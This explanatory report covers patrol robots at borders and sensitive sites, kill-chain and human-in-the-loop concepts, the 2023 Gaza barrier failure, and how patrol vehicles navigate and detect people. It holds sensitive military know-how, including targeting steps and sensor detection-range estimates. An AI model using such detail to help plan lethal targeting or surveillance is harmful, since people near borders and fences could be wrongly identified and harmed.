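# Armed patrol robots at borders and sensitive sites, and the targeting chains that link them to drones

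## What patrol robots and targeting chains are

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with nobody aboard. A person can drive it remotely, its own software can drive it, or both can share the driving. A patrol robot is a UGV that watches or guards a border, a route or a site such as an air base, whether or not it carries a weapon. Some patrol robots have a machine gun on the roof. Others have only cameras but can send the pictures to a military network, whose users can send a drone to the spot. A targeting chain, which soldiers also call a "kill chain", is the series of steps from a first sighting to a strike and a check on its results.

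Uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) range from machines that a soldier can carry to machines the size of a tank. *Uncrewed Ground Systems* (2023), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sorts them partly by how they move. Wheeled vehicles use the least power but perform badly off road. Tracked vehicles can cross open country, but they are noisy and slow and use a lot of power. Legged machines handle rough ground well, though today's are small and can carry only light weapons. Most UGVs also have a payload, which might be medical supplies, extra sensors or a gun, and a control system, which consists of an operator, a screen and a communications link.

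The institute's researchers did their interviews in late 2021 and early 2022, when armies used uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) mainly to find and dispose of mines and bombs. Armies have since tried other uses. *Ukraine’s Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025) describes a December 2024 attack in which a Ukrainian brigade used surveillance drones, explosive robots and armed ground robots together against Russian positions near Hlyboke.

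### Who drives, who identifies, who fires

A patrol robot described as "autonomous" may do only some tasks by itself. It might drive itself, for example, while a person identifies targets and decides whether to release a weapon. UNIDIR uses "autonomy" for navigation and object recognition, and sets aside the use of a lethal payload. Finabel (2024), a cooperation body for European armies, gives a more detailed list of tasks that a machine might take over, including path planning, collision avoidance, target identification, threat evaluation, the decision to engage and the decision to abort. Finabel also mentions the Guardium, an Israeli patrol vehicle whose autonomous functions had no explicit link to combat or lethal force.

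A vehicle can drive itself along a fence all night while the gun on its roof fires only when a person triggers it. The reverse is also possible, with a soldier steering by joystick while software marks every human shape on the screen.

Software may detect a warm object, identify it as a person and follow it across a field without anyone having decided that the person may be attacked. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a weapon as semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets to engage, even if the weapon acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to the operator and times the shot. A target nomination is a proposal, made by software or a person, that a detected object be considered for attack.

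An unarmed robot can still help to kill by locating targets for other weapons. UNIDIR lists target acquisition among the military functions of UGVs, separately from strikes. To support a strike, the robot has to supply little more than a location and some reason to think that what is there is a target. The American directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a patrol vehicle that carries only a camera, even when that camera supplies the coordinates for a strike.

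### The gun and the drone

An armed patrol robot usually carries a remote weapon station, a powered gun mount with cameras. An operator aims and fires the gun remotely, using a screen. Remote weapon stations are also used on crewed vehicles, where gunners can then stay behind armour, and in fixed posts such as the pillboxes that Israel built along the Gaza fence in the late 2000s.

A loitering munition is a drone that can wait in the air for a target, unlike most missiles. It destroys itself when it strikes, unlike a drone that drops a bomb and flies home. The Switchblade 600, which the US Army has bought, can travel dozens of miles and circle for more than 40 minutes before it strikes, according to ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication. Some loitering munitions need no operator to choose their targets. Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters,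 which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Harpy finds radars by the signals they transmit, a method that would not detect a person near a fence.

### Six steps from sighting to strike

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on Earth. The phrase became an unofficial Air Force slogan, which later grew to include "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The American military now uses the six words for dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets identified too late to include in the ordinary plan.

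- Find: a sensor or a person notices something that might be a target.
- Fix: people or software work out where it is and, as far as they can, what it is.
- Track: sensors keep hold of it while it moves.
- Target: someone decides whether to attack it, and with which weapon.
- Engage: the weapon fires, or the drone dives.
- Assess: someone checks what the strike hit and whether to strike again.

A kill chain does not have to end in a killing. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference guide, applies the same six steps to airdrops and information operations. The British Army uses three verbs (sense, decide, attack) to explain its Asgard targeting network to the public.

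Not all armies divide the targeting chain at the same points, and where they divide it matters most for identification. Italy, in a reservation to the targeting doctrine published by NATO (2022), holds that in dynamic targeting a force makes its positive identification during the "fix" step. On that reading, the people who later choose a weapon work from an identification already made.

One American strike illustrates the timing of a targeting chain. Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, describes how someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003. At 2:48 commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. Most of that hour passed before the bomber was re-routed, but the times do not show how much of the delay was spent judging whether the man was Hussein and how much was spent passing messages. The crater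 did not establish who had been there, and American troops captured Hussein alive that December.

### What happens if the person does nothing

Two phrases describe the person's place in the chain. With a human in the loop, the system attacks only after a person approves that particular attack, so nobody is shot if the operator faints, loses the link or cannot decide. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

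The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses "in the loop" for the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for its operator-supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. These terms only loosely match their plain English meanings. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, so a single approval can cover several vehicles. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones that a brigade sends against such a formation 20 minutes after first detecting it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is uncertain whether an approval given before they scattered still covers a lone tank in the search area.

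Often the hardware allows either arrangement. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, since a drone can carry out the whole mission while the operator supervises. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. An outsider could not tell from looking at the drone which rule its owners follow.

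American policy does not require a human in the loop either, as Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though officials and commentators often say it does. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what counts as appropriate varies with the weapon and the setting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved revised targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine, which Bloomberg reporters later reviewed, describes current systems as having a human in the loop and anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The two statements can both be true, because the doctrine's chapter is about future systems and the official was talking about current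 ones.

### One sighting, three endings

In an invented example, a wheeled patrol robot is driving itself along a fence at two in the morning when its thermal camera detects a warm shape, low to the ground, 300 metres beyond the fence. Software labels the shape a person and alerts a control room some kilometres away. The operator there stops the robot, zooms in and sees a man crouching with something long in one hand.

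Suppose the operator sends two soldiers, who drive out, shine a torch through the fence and find a farmer mending an irrigation pipe. The robot has found and fixed the man, and the targeting chain has stopped there. The soldiers who determined what he was doing were close enough to ask him. If the software had mistaken a goat for a man, they would only have wasted a drive.

Suppose the robot carries a remote weapon station and the operator mistakes the pipe for a rifle. The cameras on the vehicle also aim its gun, so the whole chain can run through one machine and one screen. Whoever fires has watched the man since the alert, but only as a pale figure on a dark background, and cannot undo the shot. If the force has put a human in the loop, the gun fires only on the operator's command, whereas with a human on the loop, it fires unless the operator stops it in time.

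Suppose instead that the robot has no gun and the operator calls a drone. The operator nominates the man as a target by sending coordinates, a still image and the word "armed" to an officer at a headquarters, who has not seen the man crouch or put the long object down to rub his hands. The officer approves, and a loitering munition circling some way off turns towards the fence. While it flies, the farmer may finish his repair and leave, or his son may come out with a lamp. If the munition carries a camera and its link still works, somebody can look again and call off the attack. Otherwise the strike relies on what the robot's camera showed several minutes earlier.

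The farmer behaves the same way each time. The cases differ in how close the decision-makers are to him, how many steps the sighting passes through before it reaches them, and whether anyone can still reverse the decision.

### The argument about time

Concern about linking ground robots to drones is largely about that officer at the headquarters. When sightings travelled by radio and telephone, the delays were a nuisance, but they also gave people a chance to ask another unit or take a second look at the pipe. Critics fear that once machines pass sightings directly to each other, nominations will arrive faster than anyone can examine them, and approval will involve little more than a click. They want to protect decision time, which is the time a person has to examine a nomination and approve or reject it, excluding transmission, queueing and flight. Campaigners who call for "meaningful human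 control" over weapons are asking for more than time, but control is of little use without time to exercise it. In its revised doctrine, the Pentagon warns commanders against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

Soldiers have serious reasons to want a faster targeting chain. Targets move, and a gun crew that has just fired will not stay in place for long. The enemy has a chain too, so when two forces spot each other at the same moment, the slower one is likely to be hit first. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, said of Asgard, "What took hours, now takes minutes." The army lists faster decision-making and better accuracy among the system's benefits. The American doctrine goes further, stating that the speed of future warfare, together with rivals' advances in AI, may require "completely autonomous systems". Some targeting experts also hope that connected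 systems will catch mistakes, for instance by checking a proposed target against Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

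## Where robots patrol borders and sensitive sites

Most robots that patrol borders and bases carry cameras and a loudspeaker, and the people watching the camera feeds send soldiers or guards when something looks wrong. Israel has gone furthest in arming them, first mounting machine guns on fixed posts and later a gun on a moving vehicle. Elsewhere, armed versions are mostly prototypes or have only been promised by officials. Shephard Media's *Armed UGVs become a mature reality as battlefield roles expand* reports that armies, except in Ukraine, have adopted armed ground vehicles more slowly than armed drones.

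Company brochures suggest wider use. Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms maker, advertises "semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes" and room for more than 1,200 kg of equipment in *Border Patrol Vehicles*, but doesn't name a customer. A statement from the force that owns the machine, or a record of what it bought, is better evidence. Here, "deployed" means that a force has used the robot on real patrols, even in a pilot programme, "trialled" means that a force has only tested it, and "announced" means that it is still a plan or an order.

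### Guns on fixed posts

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had remote-controlled guns along the Gaza fence before they had a patrol vehicle armed with one. They began installing the system, Sentry Tech, in 2007 and completed it in 2008. It is a line of pillboxes hundreds of metres apart, each with a heavy machine gun under a protective dome. Cameras, radar, ground sensors and drones send data to a control room, where one soldier can open a dome and fire at people up to about 1,500 metres away. The system can find a target and keep the gun pointed at it, but a person has to fire.

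Soldiers have reportedly shot dozens of people with these guns, and the first reported death came during Israel's offensive in Gaza in December 2008. Israeli sources called the procedure for authorising a kill "complex" but said it could take less than two minutes. That time presumably includes relaying messages, so whoever gave permission had even less time to look at the person on the screen. The sources also said that soldiers mainly fired warning shots, and often didn't need to fire at all because people retreated when they saw a dome open.

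South Korea's SGR-A1 is better known, but there is much less evidence of its use. Samsung Techwin, a Samsung defence subsidiary, built it in the 2000s to replace human sentries in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. It is a fixed post with cameras, a light machine gun and a speaker for challenging intruders. The South Korean army tested it in the zone in 2010. It is unclear whether the trial led to lasting use.

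Writers on autonomous weapons still disagree about whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. Some early accounts described an automatic mode that needed no human decision. Samsung Techwin denied this in 2010, saying the machine could watch automatically but not shoot automatically. As with Anduril's drones, both accounts may be true if the hardware allowed automatic fire and the army's version had that function switched off. A later South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, shows how this can happen. It guards sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and its maker acknowledges that it can fire automatically but reports that every customer has set it to require human confirmation.

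### From the Guardium to the Jaguar

The Guardium is a driverless buggy, about three metres long, that began patrolling the Gaza fence in a pilot programme in 2008. G-Nius, a joint venture of Israel Aerospace Industries and Elbit, built it. A sergeant in the unit recalled that in its first years it "broke down constantly, and often needed to be rescued" (Rees, 2012, *Guardium UGV Proves Reliability to Support IDF Patrols*).

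The Guardium could carry lethal or less lethal weapons that operators would control from a main control centre, according to Defense Update's *Guardium Autonomous Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV)*, but the IDF (2012) wrote that the vehicle on the fence "is unarmed". The IDF is the better source because it owned the vehicles. Both statements can be true if Defense Update was describing an option offered to buyers and the IDF was describing the vehicle it deployed.

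The army has given examples of how operators used the robot. On one patrol, they saw a person approaching the fence, ordered the person through the loudspeaker to freeze, and called ground forces. On another, they noticed a single footprint on the dirt path and alerted the army's trackers. After attackers broke through the fence from Egypt in August 2012, a Guardium patrolled the area for 80 hours until workers could repair the fence. The operators sat in a control room with steering wheels, pedals and joysticks. They worked six-hour shifts "glued to a screen", as the head of the Guardium division put it.

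In the same 2012 account the IDF promised a larger successor within two years, based on a Ford F-350 pickup and with a weapon on top. In 2015 The Jerusalem Post reported that the pickup would replace the Guardium that year and could carry a remotely controlled weapon. One soldier would drive it and another would study its pictures, according to iHLS's *Advanced Weapon System to Be Installed on IDF UGV*, an undated report from the same period, which put the weapon a few months away. BGR reported in 2016 that the trucks had become operational that February, still unarmed. Machine guns were then due at the beginning of 2017, according to CounterVortex's *Israel to deploy armed robot vehicles on Gaza border*, a blog post that relays a Fox News interview with an Israeli official. Because the planned date for the weapon kept moving, these reports are poor evidence that armed trucks ever patrolled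 the fence.

G-Nius's owners had already closed the company in 2016 after failing to find foreign buyers, according to Defense News' *G-Nius Folds From Low Interest in Unmanned Ground Systems*. Israel's defence ministry had put more than 250 million shekels, about $66 million, into its research and development. The army got "several operational prototypes", which it ran on the northern and southern borders under the pilot programme. An Elbit executive recalled plenty of interest in the vehicles, "but no business to speak of". The Guardium patrolled a dangerous border for years, so it counts as deployed, but it never became a standard product that armies ordered in quantity. The vehicles reportedly stayed in Israeli service after the company closed, and the army planned to replace them with the pickups.

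In April 2021 the army gave its clearest statement that a patrol vehicle carried a gun. The Jaguar has a 7.62 mm machine gun that works whether the vehicle is still or moving, according to the IDF's *‘Jaguar’* (2021). It can drive itself to a chosen point and steer round obstacles, while observers and commanders keep "full operational control". That phrase doesn't specify who approves a shot, but soldiers fire the gun from a remote command post, according to Shephard Media's *Jaguar prowls into action*, so on the published evidence the gun has a human in the loop.

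By September 2021 the Jaguar was patrolling the Gaza border and helping to enforce the Israeli blockade of the territory, Israel Hayom (2021) reported. If an enemy captures the Jaguar, it can transmit its exact position to a drone so that the drone can destroy it, The Jerusalem Post reported that summer. The army's 2021 account includes no fleet size or mention of shooting, and the Jaguar's present status is unclear.

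### American robots without guns

The United States has put patrol robots at some very sensitive sites without arming them. The US Army and Navy began developing the Mobile Detection Assessment and Response System (MDARS) in the late 1980s to watch over warehouses and storage yards. It became a diesel-powered vehicle about the size of a small car that drives set routes, looks for intruders and can check radio tags on stored goods. After an alarm, an operator looks through the cameras and can speak to whoever is there before guards arrive.

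The Army tried MDARS in the 2000s at Hawthorne Army Depot, a huge ammunition store in Nevada. In 2010 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, deployed a first vehicle at the Nevada National Security Site, the former nuclear test range. The case for using robots at such sites is that they are vast, hardly anything happens on most nights, and a guard who drives the same loop for years may stop looking closely. It is unclear whether any of these vehicles still patrol.

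Newer American purchases are mostly of four-legged machines. In July 2026 the US Air Force gave notice that it intended to award a contract without competition at Dyess Air Force Base in Texas. The notice is titled *Quadrupedal Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (GovContractFinder, 2026). The US border agency has also been looking for self-driving surveillance vehicles, according to a copy of its notice on Govly, a contracting website.

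The planned purchase that drew the most attention was by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports migrants. On 27 August 2026 ICE published an entry called "Boston Dynamics SPOT Robots Procurement" in a public database of planned purchases. Spot is a dog-sized robot that climbs stairs and carries cameras. According to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026), ICE expected to spend $1 million to $2 million without inviting rival bids, and named Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, as the place of performance. News reports soon gave the figure less precisely, as "up to $2 million" in NHPR (2026) and "at least $2 million" in Caldwell's *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* (2026), which relayed an NBC report.

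ICE asked for a remotely operated robot for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" where people might be at risk, according to the entry reproduced by the opinion site RedState. The entry opens with the Department of Homeland Security's duty to secure the border, but the stated need is narrower, and nothing in it suggests that the robot would carry a weapon or patrol a fence.

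By late September, ICE had committed $1.3 million to a Connecticut company, Radeco, for four robots and accessories within six months, according to Scripps News' *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*. The Next Web had earlier guessed at a fleet in the low tens, based on a list price of about $75,000 a robot. The order comes to $325,000 a robot, including sensors for radiation and toxic gas and a five-foot arm for looking on top of closets and bunk beds. ICE mentions tunnels under the south-western border as one place to send the robots, and the arm suggests that it also expects to search places where people live.

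Boston Dynamics says its terms of sale forbid customers to use its robots "as weapons, or to enable weapons", or to harm or intimidate anyone. Read plainly, the ban on enabling weapons would rule out using Spot to find a target for somebody else's drone, a use that the Pentagon's directive does not cover. The company also led six robot makers in a 2022 pledge not to arm their machines.

A contract does little to control how a robot is used once it is in the field, though. In FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, imagined agents using robot dogs to corral migrants. He said the practical checks would be the agent holding the controller, how the government had set up its network, and lawsuits or oversight afterwards. Boston Dynamics could do nothing in the moment. The company told Scripps News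 that any suggestion that the robots would support detentions or deportations was false. ICE has not announced where it will use them.

### Russia, China and India

Russia has made the boldest official claims about armed robots at sensitive sites. In 2014, its Strategic Missile Forces announced that mobile robots able to detect and destroy targets would guard five ballistic missile sites. The robot in reports from that year was a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. Beyond the announcement and trials, there is little independent evidence that the robots have entered routine service.

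The Marker is an experimental ground vehicle developed by the Russian company Android Technics and the Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian state body for military technology. Russian officials announced in 2021 that it would help guard the Vostochny space launch site in Russia's far east, and accounts of the tests that followed describe patrolling and surveillance. In early 2023, Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, said several Markers had arrived in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, for trials with weapons. Because the same vehicle can be used for security at one site and for combat at another, a report that the Marker is in service is of little use without a place and a date.

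Media in India, a rival of China, reported in 2021 that the Chinese army had sent dozens of Sharp Claw vehicles, small tracked robots with a machine gun, to Tibet, some of them to the border with India. China did not publicly confirm the numbers. Chinese sources have been more open about a project using unarmed robots. In late 2025 the robot maker UBTech announced a contract to supply humanoid robots for a centre at Fangchenggang, near Vietnam. The robots would be tested at border crossings, where they would guide travellers and help with inspections and patrols.

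The Indian Army has bought about 100 four-legged robots, which it calls MULEs, and marched some of them in its Army Day parade in January 2025. They carry loads and cameras over mountain ground that wheeled vehicles can't cross. Some press accounts say a small firearm can be mounted on them, but these accounts do not establish that any of the robots patrols with one. A start-up at the Indian Institute of Technology in Guwahati also said in 2025 that the army was testing its border surveillance robot.

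### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

The Gaza border had more remote sensors and guns than almost any other when Hamas attacked. Less than two years earlier, Israel had finished a $1.1 billion barrier there with radar, cameras, underground sensors and remotely controlled weapons. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*, attackers used cheap drones to knock out cameras and weapons, knocked down the fence with tractors and flew over it. About 5,500 people crossed through 114 breaches under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones, according to army figures reported by JNS.

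The drone attacks on the guns and cameras only partly explain the failure, and the army's investigators spread the blame much more widely. A military official described the outcome as a "complete failure" to prevent the assault, and Sasipornkarn (2025), in *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*, reports that the army had grossly underestimated what Hamas could do. In inquiries the IDF released in February 2025, investigators found that the army had expected, at worst, about 70 attackers from two places. Intelligence officers had assumed for years that Hamas did not want a large war and that they would get a warning if it changed its mind. According to Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, they had missed at least ten warning signs in two years.

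According to Zitun's summary, investigators found that the barrier created a false sense of security and that confidence in it led the army to station fewer troops along the border. The summary does not mention remote guns or patrol robots, but the finding is more useful for judging patrol robots than the drone story is. A better gun or a tougher camera would not have replaced the soldiers the army had moved elsewhere because it trusted the guns and cameras.

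Sighting attackers early is of little use if nobody can act on the report quickly, as happened at Nahal Oz, a base less than a kilometre from Gaza. At 6:31 a.m. a lookout saw the first attackers before they breached the fence and reported them immediately. At 6:38 another lookout reported a large group coming through about a kilometre from the base. The lookouts tried to call for mortar fire on the gap, but communication problems and fighting at the outpost that had the mortars prevented it. The first air strike near the base came at 7:41, seventy minutes after the first sighting. About 250 attackers eventually entered the base, and 53 soldiers died there, including 16 lookouts.

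The inquiry into the base found failings that had nothing to do with remote technology. Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that one sentry guarded the whole base. The watchtowers were empty, their machine guns were locked in a store, and the tank crews were not on standby. About half the usual force was at home for the weekend, under a policy that assumed attackers would come on a weekday, and nobody had ever practised defending the base. Hamas knew much of this, partly from photographs that soldiers had posted online.

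Officers had proposed replacing outdated machine guns on the border with more effective cannons, but their superiors reportedly refused on budget grounds, according to The Jerusalem Post. Only 14 tanks had crews that morning. A later review also faulted the air force for having no way to counter low-altitude threats, JNS reported. Drones like those that struck the cameras and guns are such a threat.

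An outside review graded the army's inquiries in 2025, and Ynetnews reported that only nine earned the top mark for being thorough and reliable. The inquiry into the defensive concept along the Gaza border was one of the nine. The inquiry into drones and paragliders got the middle grade, for work that was partial or lacked conclusions. The finding about misplaced confidence in the barrier therefore has good support, while the army's account of the low-altitude attack is weaker. It remains hard to judge how many remote guns the drones disabled, and how much longer the line would have held with all of them working. Even with every gun working, planners had designed the defence for a far smaller attack.

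### Status of the main systems

| System and place | Weapon, and who fires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Tech, Gaza fence | Heavy machine gun in a fixed post; remote soldier | Deployed from 2007–08; attackers struck remote guns on the barrier in 2023; present status unclear |
| SGR-A1, Korean demilitarized zone | Machine gun on a fixed post; maker denies automatic fire | Trialled in 2010; present status unclear |
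| Guardium, Gaza fence | None in army use | Deployed from 2008 as a pilot; joint venture closed in 2016; army planned to replace it |
| Ford F-350 patrol trucks, Gaza fence | None in 2016; guns planned | Deployed from 2016; armed version announced |
| Jaguar, Gaza fence | 7.62 mm machine gun; remote soldier | Deployed in 2021; fleet size and present status unclear |
| MDARS, Nevada depot and nuclear site | None | Trialled in the 2000s, deployed from 2010; present status unclear |
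| Spot, for ICE | None; maker forbids it | Announced; four ordered in September 2026 |
| Missile-base robots, Russia | Machine gun; firing rules unclear | Announced in 2014, with trials |
| Marker, Vostochny | None reported there | Trialled from about 2021; some reportedly sent to Ukraine in 2023 |
| Sharp Claw, Tibet | Machine gun; firing rules unclear | Indian media reported deployment in 2021; unconfirmed |
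| Humanoid robots, China–Vietnam border | None | Announced in 2025 |
| MULE, Indian Army | Cameras and loads; firearm reported as an option | Bought and paraded by 2025; armed patrols unconfirmed |

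## How a patrol vehicle finds its way and detects people

Several times a second, an autonomous patrol vehicle works out where it is, updates a map of the ground around it, chooses a path and checks its sensor data for anything new. If something has appeared or moved, software tries to classify it, tracks it from one image to the next, and either alerts an operator or ignores it. Driving and detecting people use many of the same sensors, but a vehicle can be good at one and poor at the other.

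### Finding its position

Outdoors, the simplest way for a patrol vehicle to find its position is satellite navigation (GNSS), such as GPS. An ordinary receiver can be several metres out, enough to put a vehicle on the wrong side of a fence. Corrections from a fixed station, a method called RTK, can reduce the error to about a centimetre. HUN-REN SZTAKI's *Experimental autonomous ground vehicles*, a page from a Hungarian computing and control institute, gives that figure for its test vehicles. Their receivers produce up to 20 satellite fixes a second, and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning, fill the gaps.

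Trees and tall buildings can block satellite signals, and an enemy can jam them. The vehicle then has to infer its movement from its surroundings. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures distances by timing pulses of light. Software lines up each scan with the previous one to calculate how far the vehicle has moved. Small errors add up, so the software also compares the scans with a stored map. It can use landmarks in camera images in a similar way.

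Researchers at the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU) have long worked on navigation without satellites. One of them, quoted by CTU (2026), said the open problems include camera images degraded by weather and places without suitable structure for lidar. A border can be such a place, because a laser scanner gets much the same readings at every point along a straight fence across flat ground, unlike in a warehouse yard, which has corners. CTU's *Technologies for enhanced resilience and robustness of cyberphysical systems* also lists outages and jamming among the subjects of a Czech project that runs until 2028.

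### Judging the ground

At a fixed site, people can map the ground before the first patrol. In CTU's *System for localization and navigation of autonomous robots*, software flattens a 3D scan of the site into a floor plan that marks where a robot can drive, and the system generates patrol routes from that plan. On patrol, the robot keeps updating a local 3D model so it can steer around new obstacles, such as a parked truck.

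DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested fast uncrewed vehicles off road in its RACER programme. Off road, a vehicle has to assess much of the ground as it reaches it. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method. The software divides a 100-metre square around the vehicle into cells 40 cm across and gives each cell a maximum speed and a score, which is higher for ground that is harder or riskier to cross. A planner then compares many possible paths. It adds up the scores of the cells along each path, plus a penalty for ending far from the destination, and rules out paths that break a speed limit. The vehicle sets off along the path with the lowest total, and the software soon recalculates everything with new data.

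The hard part of planning a route is rating how difficult each patch of ground is to cross. Simple systems use only the shape of the ground, such as its slope, roughness and height. Tall grass and a low wall can have much the same shape in a laser scan, so the robot stops in front of grass it could easily push through.

In *PIVOT*, Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a Warthog, an off-road research robot, five times over a 1,277-metre route. Judging the terrain by shape alone, the robot drove itself for 59.6% of the distance, including the whole parking lot but only 22.7% of the woods and 12.3% of the grass. The team then added a fallback. When the planner found no path, the system sent lidar images of the blocked patch to GPT-5, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, which estimated how much the robot would shake, slip and drain its battery there. The share driven without help rose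 to 97.0%, and human interventions fell from 11 to 3.

The improvement lengthened the average run from 45 minutes to 65, and the fallback needs a connection to OpenAI's servers, which the owner of a military site might not allow. In one of the three remaining interventions, the system stopped at a human dummy and asked for a person's help. That was sensible, but it is weak evidence that the robot could find a man lying in a field 300 metres away.

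Faster vehicles have less time to scan the ground ahead. Triest and colleagues trained their software to fill in parts of the map that the sensors had not yet covered, using later scans of the same ground as the correct answers. They tested four versions on an all-terrain vehicle over a snowy 1.4 km course. The version that did no filling-in needed four interventions, one for a collision. The most cautious version, which penalized map cells where its predictions were uncertain, needed one intervention and hit nothing, at an average of about 16 km/h. A less cautious version planned a path straight through some traffic cones, an example of how such software can fail on objects that were not in its training data. With so few errors on one course, the ranking could easily change in another test.

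### From a change to an alarm

A robot that drives the same route every night can check for changes since earlier drives. *Robust Moving Objects Detection in Lidar Data Exploiting Visual Cues* (2016) defines change detection as finding differences between a scene and a stored map, such as an object that has appeared or disappeared. Because the method needs a stored map, it suits a patrol better than a first drive across unknown ground. It also detects harmless changes, such as fresh snow, mown grass or a parked car.

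Some changes along a border show that people have been there and left. The University of Sopron in Hungary is developing a drone system called BorderEye to survey stretches of border every few hours. According to Világgazdaság's *Már Sopronban a csúcskategóriás drónok* (2026), the planned software would detect people, ladders and tunnel entrances in laser scans, notice new footpaths, and raise alarms.

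When the robot's camera picks up a moving object, a neural network usually classifies it. Engineers train the network on labelled images until it can draw a box round an object and attach a label and a score, such as "person, 0.83". The score is not a reliable probability, and a scarecrow may get a high one. The operator sets the score at which the system reacts. A lower threshold detects more intruders but also causes more false alarms from animals such as goats.

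Tracking software links the boxes around an object from one image to the next. It estimates where the object should be in the next image and looks for a match there. Tracking also reduces false alarms, since the system can wait until an object has been labelled "person" for a few seconds before raising an alarm. Without tracking, a camera taking ten images a second could raise up to 600 false alarms a minute about the same goat. A track breaks when someone walks behind a tree. In a crowd, the software may swap the tracks of two people as they pass each other, so an operator who marked one man as a suspect ends up following another.

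A simple rule often triggers the alarm, for example when a person is inside a marked zone after dark for more than five seconds. CTU reports that ASCIP, a Czech project for guarding infrastructure, uses a single control system that gathers and evaluates data from robots, drones and fixed cameras and can start preset processes automatically. The site's owners choose these processes. An alarm might turn on a floodlight or send a drone to look.

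### What each sensor contributes

| Sensor | What it adds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Colour and fine detail, including clothing and objects in the hand | Darkness, glare and fog; foliage and crowds hide people |
| Thermal imager | Warm bodies stand out, day or night | Ground as warm as skin; heavy rain or fog; animals are warm too; a tight group can merge into one patch |
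| Radar | Distance and speed, in darkness and most weather | Blowing branches and animals cause alarms; little detail; people close together can merge |
| Laser scanner | Precise distance and 3D shape, even in the dark | Grass can look solid; rain, fog and snow scatter the light; few points on distant objects |

At 90 metres, the lidar on SZTAKI's test vehicles would get enough measurements from a standing adult to show that something is there, but far too few to show what it is. The lidar has 64 rows of beams, takes 2,048 measurements in each full circle, and has a listed range of 90 metres, or 170 in some conditions. At 90 metres, neighbouring measurements are about 28 cm apart sideways and more than a metre apart vertically, so each sweep would hit the person about three times.

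Designers often combine sensors for this reason. Radar, for example, can detect distant movement and turn a thermal camera towards it. Combining sensors helps less when one cause disables several at once. Fog degrades cameras, thermal imagers and lidar together, and weather that stops a ground robot from seeing may also stop the drone meant to help it from flying. In the ASCIP trials, which included sites run by the fuel company ČEPRO, it proved critical how the drones behaved in conditions from fog to ice on the propellers, and the team made this the main subject of its follow-up research.

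### Detecting, recognising and identifying

An operator may see that something is there without being able to tell what it is. In 1958 John Johnson, an American night-vision scientist, worked out how much detail an observer needs to do each. He measured detail in cycles, where one cycle is a dark bar and a light bar in a striped test pattern. An image sharp enough to show four such pairs across the width of an object gives four cycles on that object. A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each cycle.

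Leachtenauer's paper for the optics society SPIE gives a later version of the Johnson criteria for military vehicles. For a 50% chance of success, an observer needs about 1 cycle across the vehicle's smallest dimension to detect it, 4 to recognise its type (such as tank or truck), and 6.4 to identify the model. A 90% chance requires 1.75 times as many cycles, by one version of the formula.

The criteria lead to a simple estimate of range. If *W* is the width of the object, *N* the number of cycles and *p* the width that one pixel covers for each metre of distance, then the greatest range is

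*R* = *W* / (2*Np*).

A hypothetical thermal camera whose pixels each cover 1 cm at 100 metres, so that *p* is 0.0001, could detect a person 50 cm wide at 2,500 metres, recognise them as human at 625 metres and meet the identification standard at about 390 metres. In practice, haze, poor contrast and a shaking vehicle all shorten these ranges. Recognition works only out to a quarter of the detection range, so about 94% of the ground on which this camera can detect someone is too far away for recognition.

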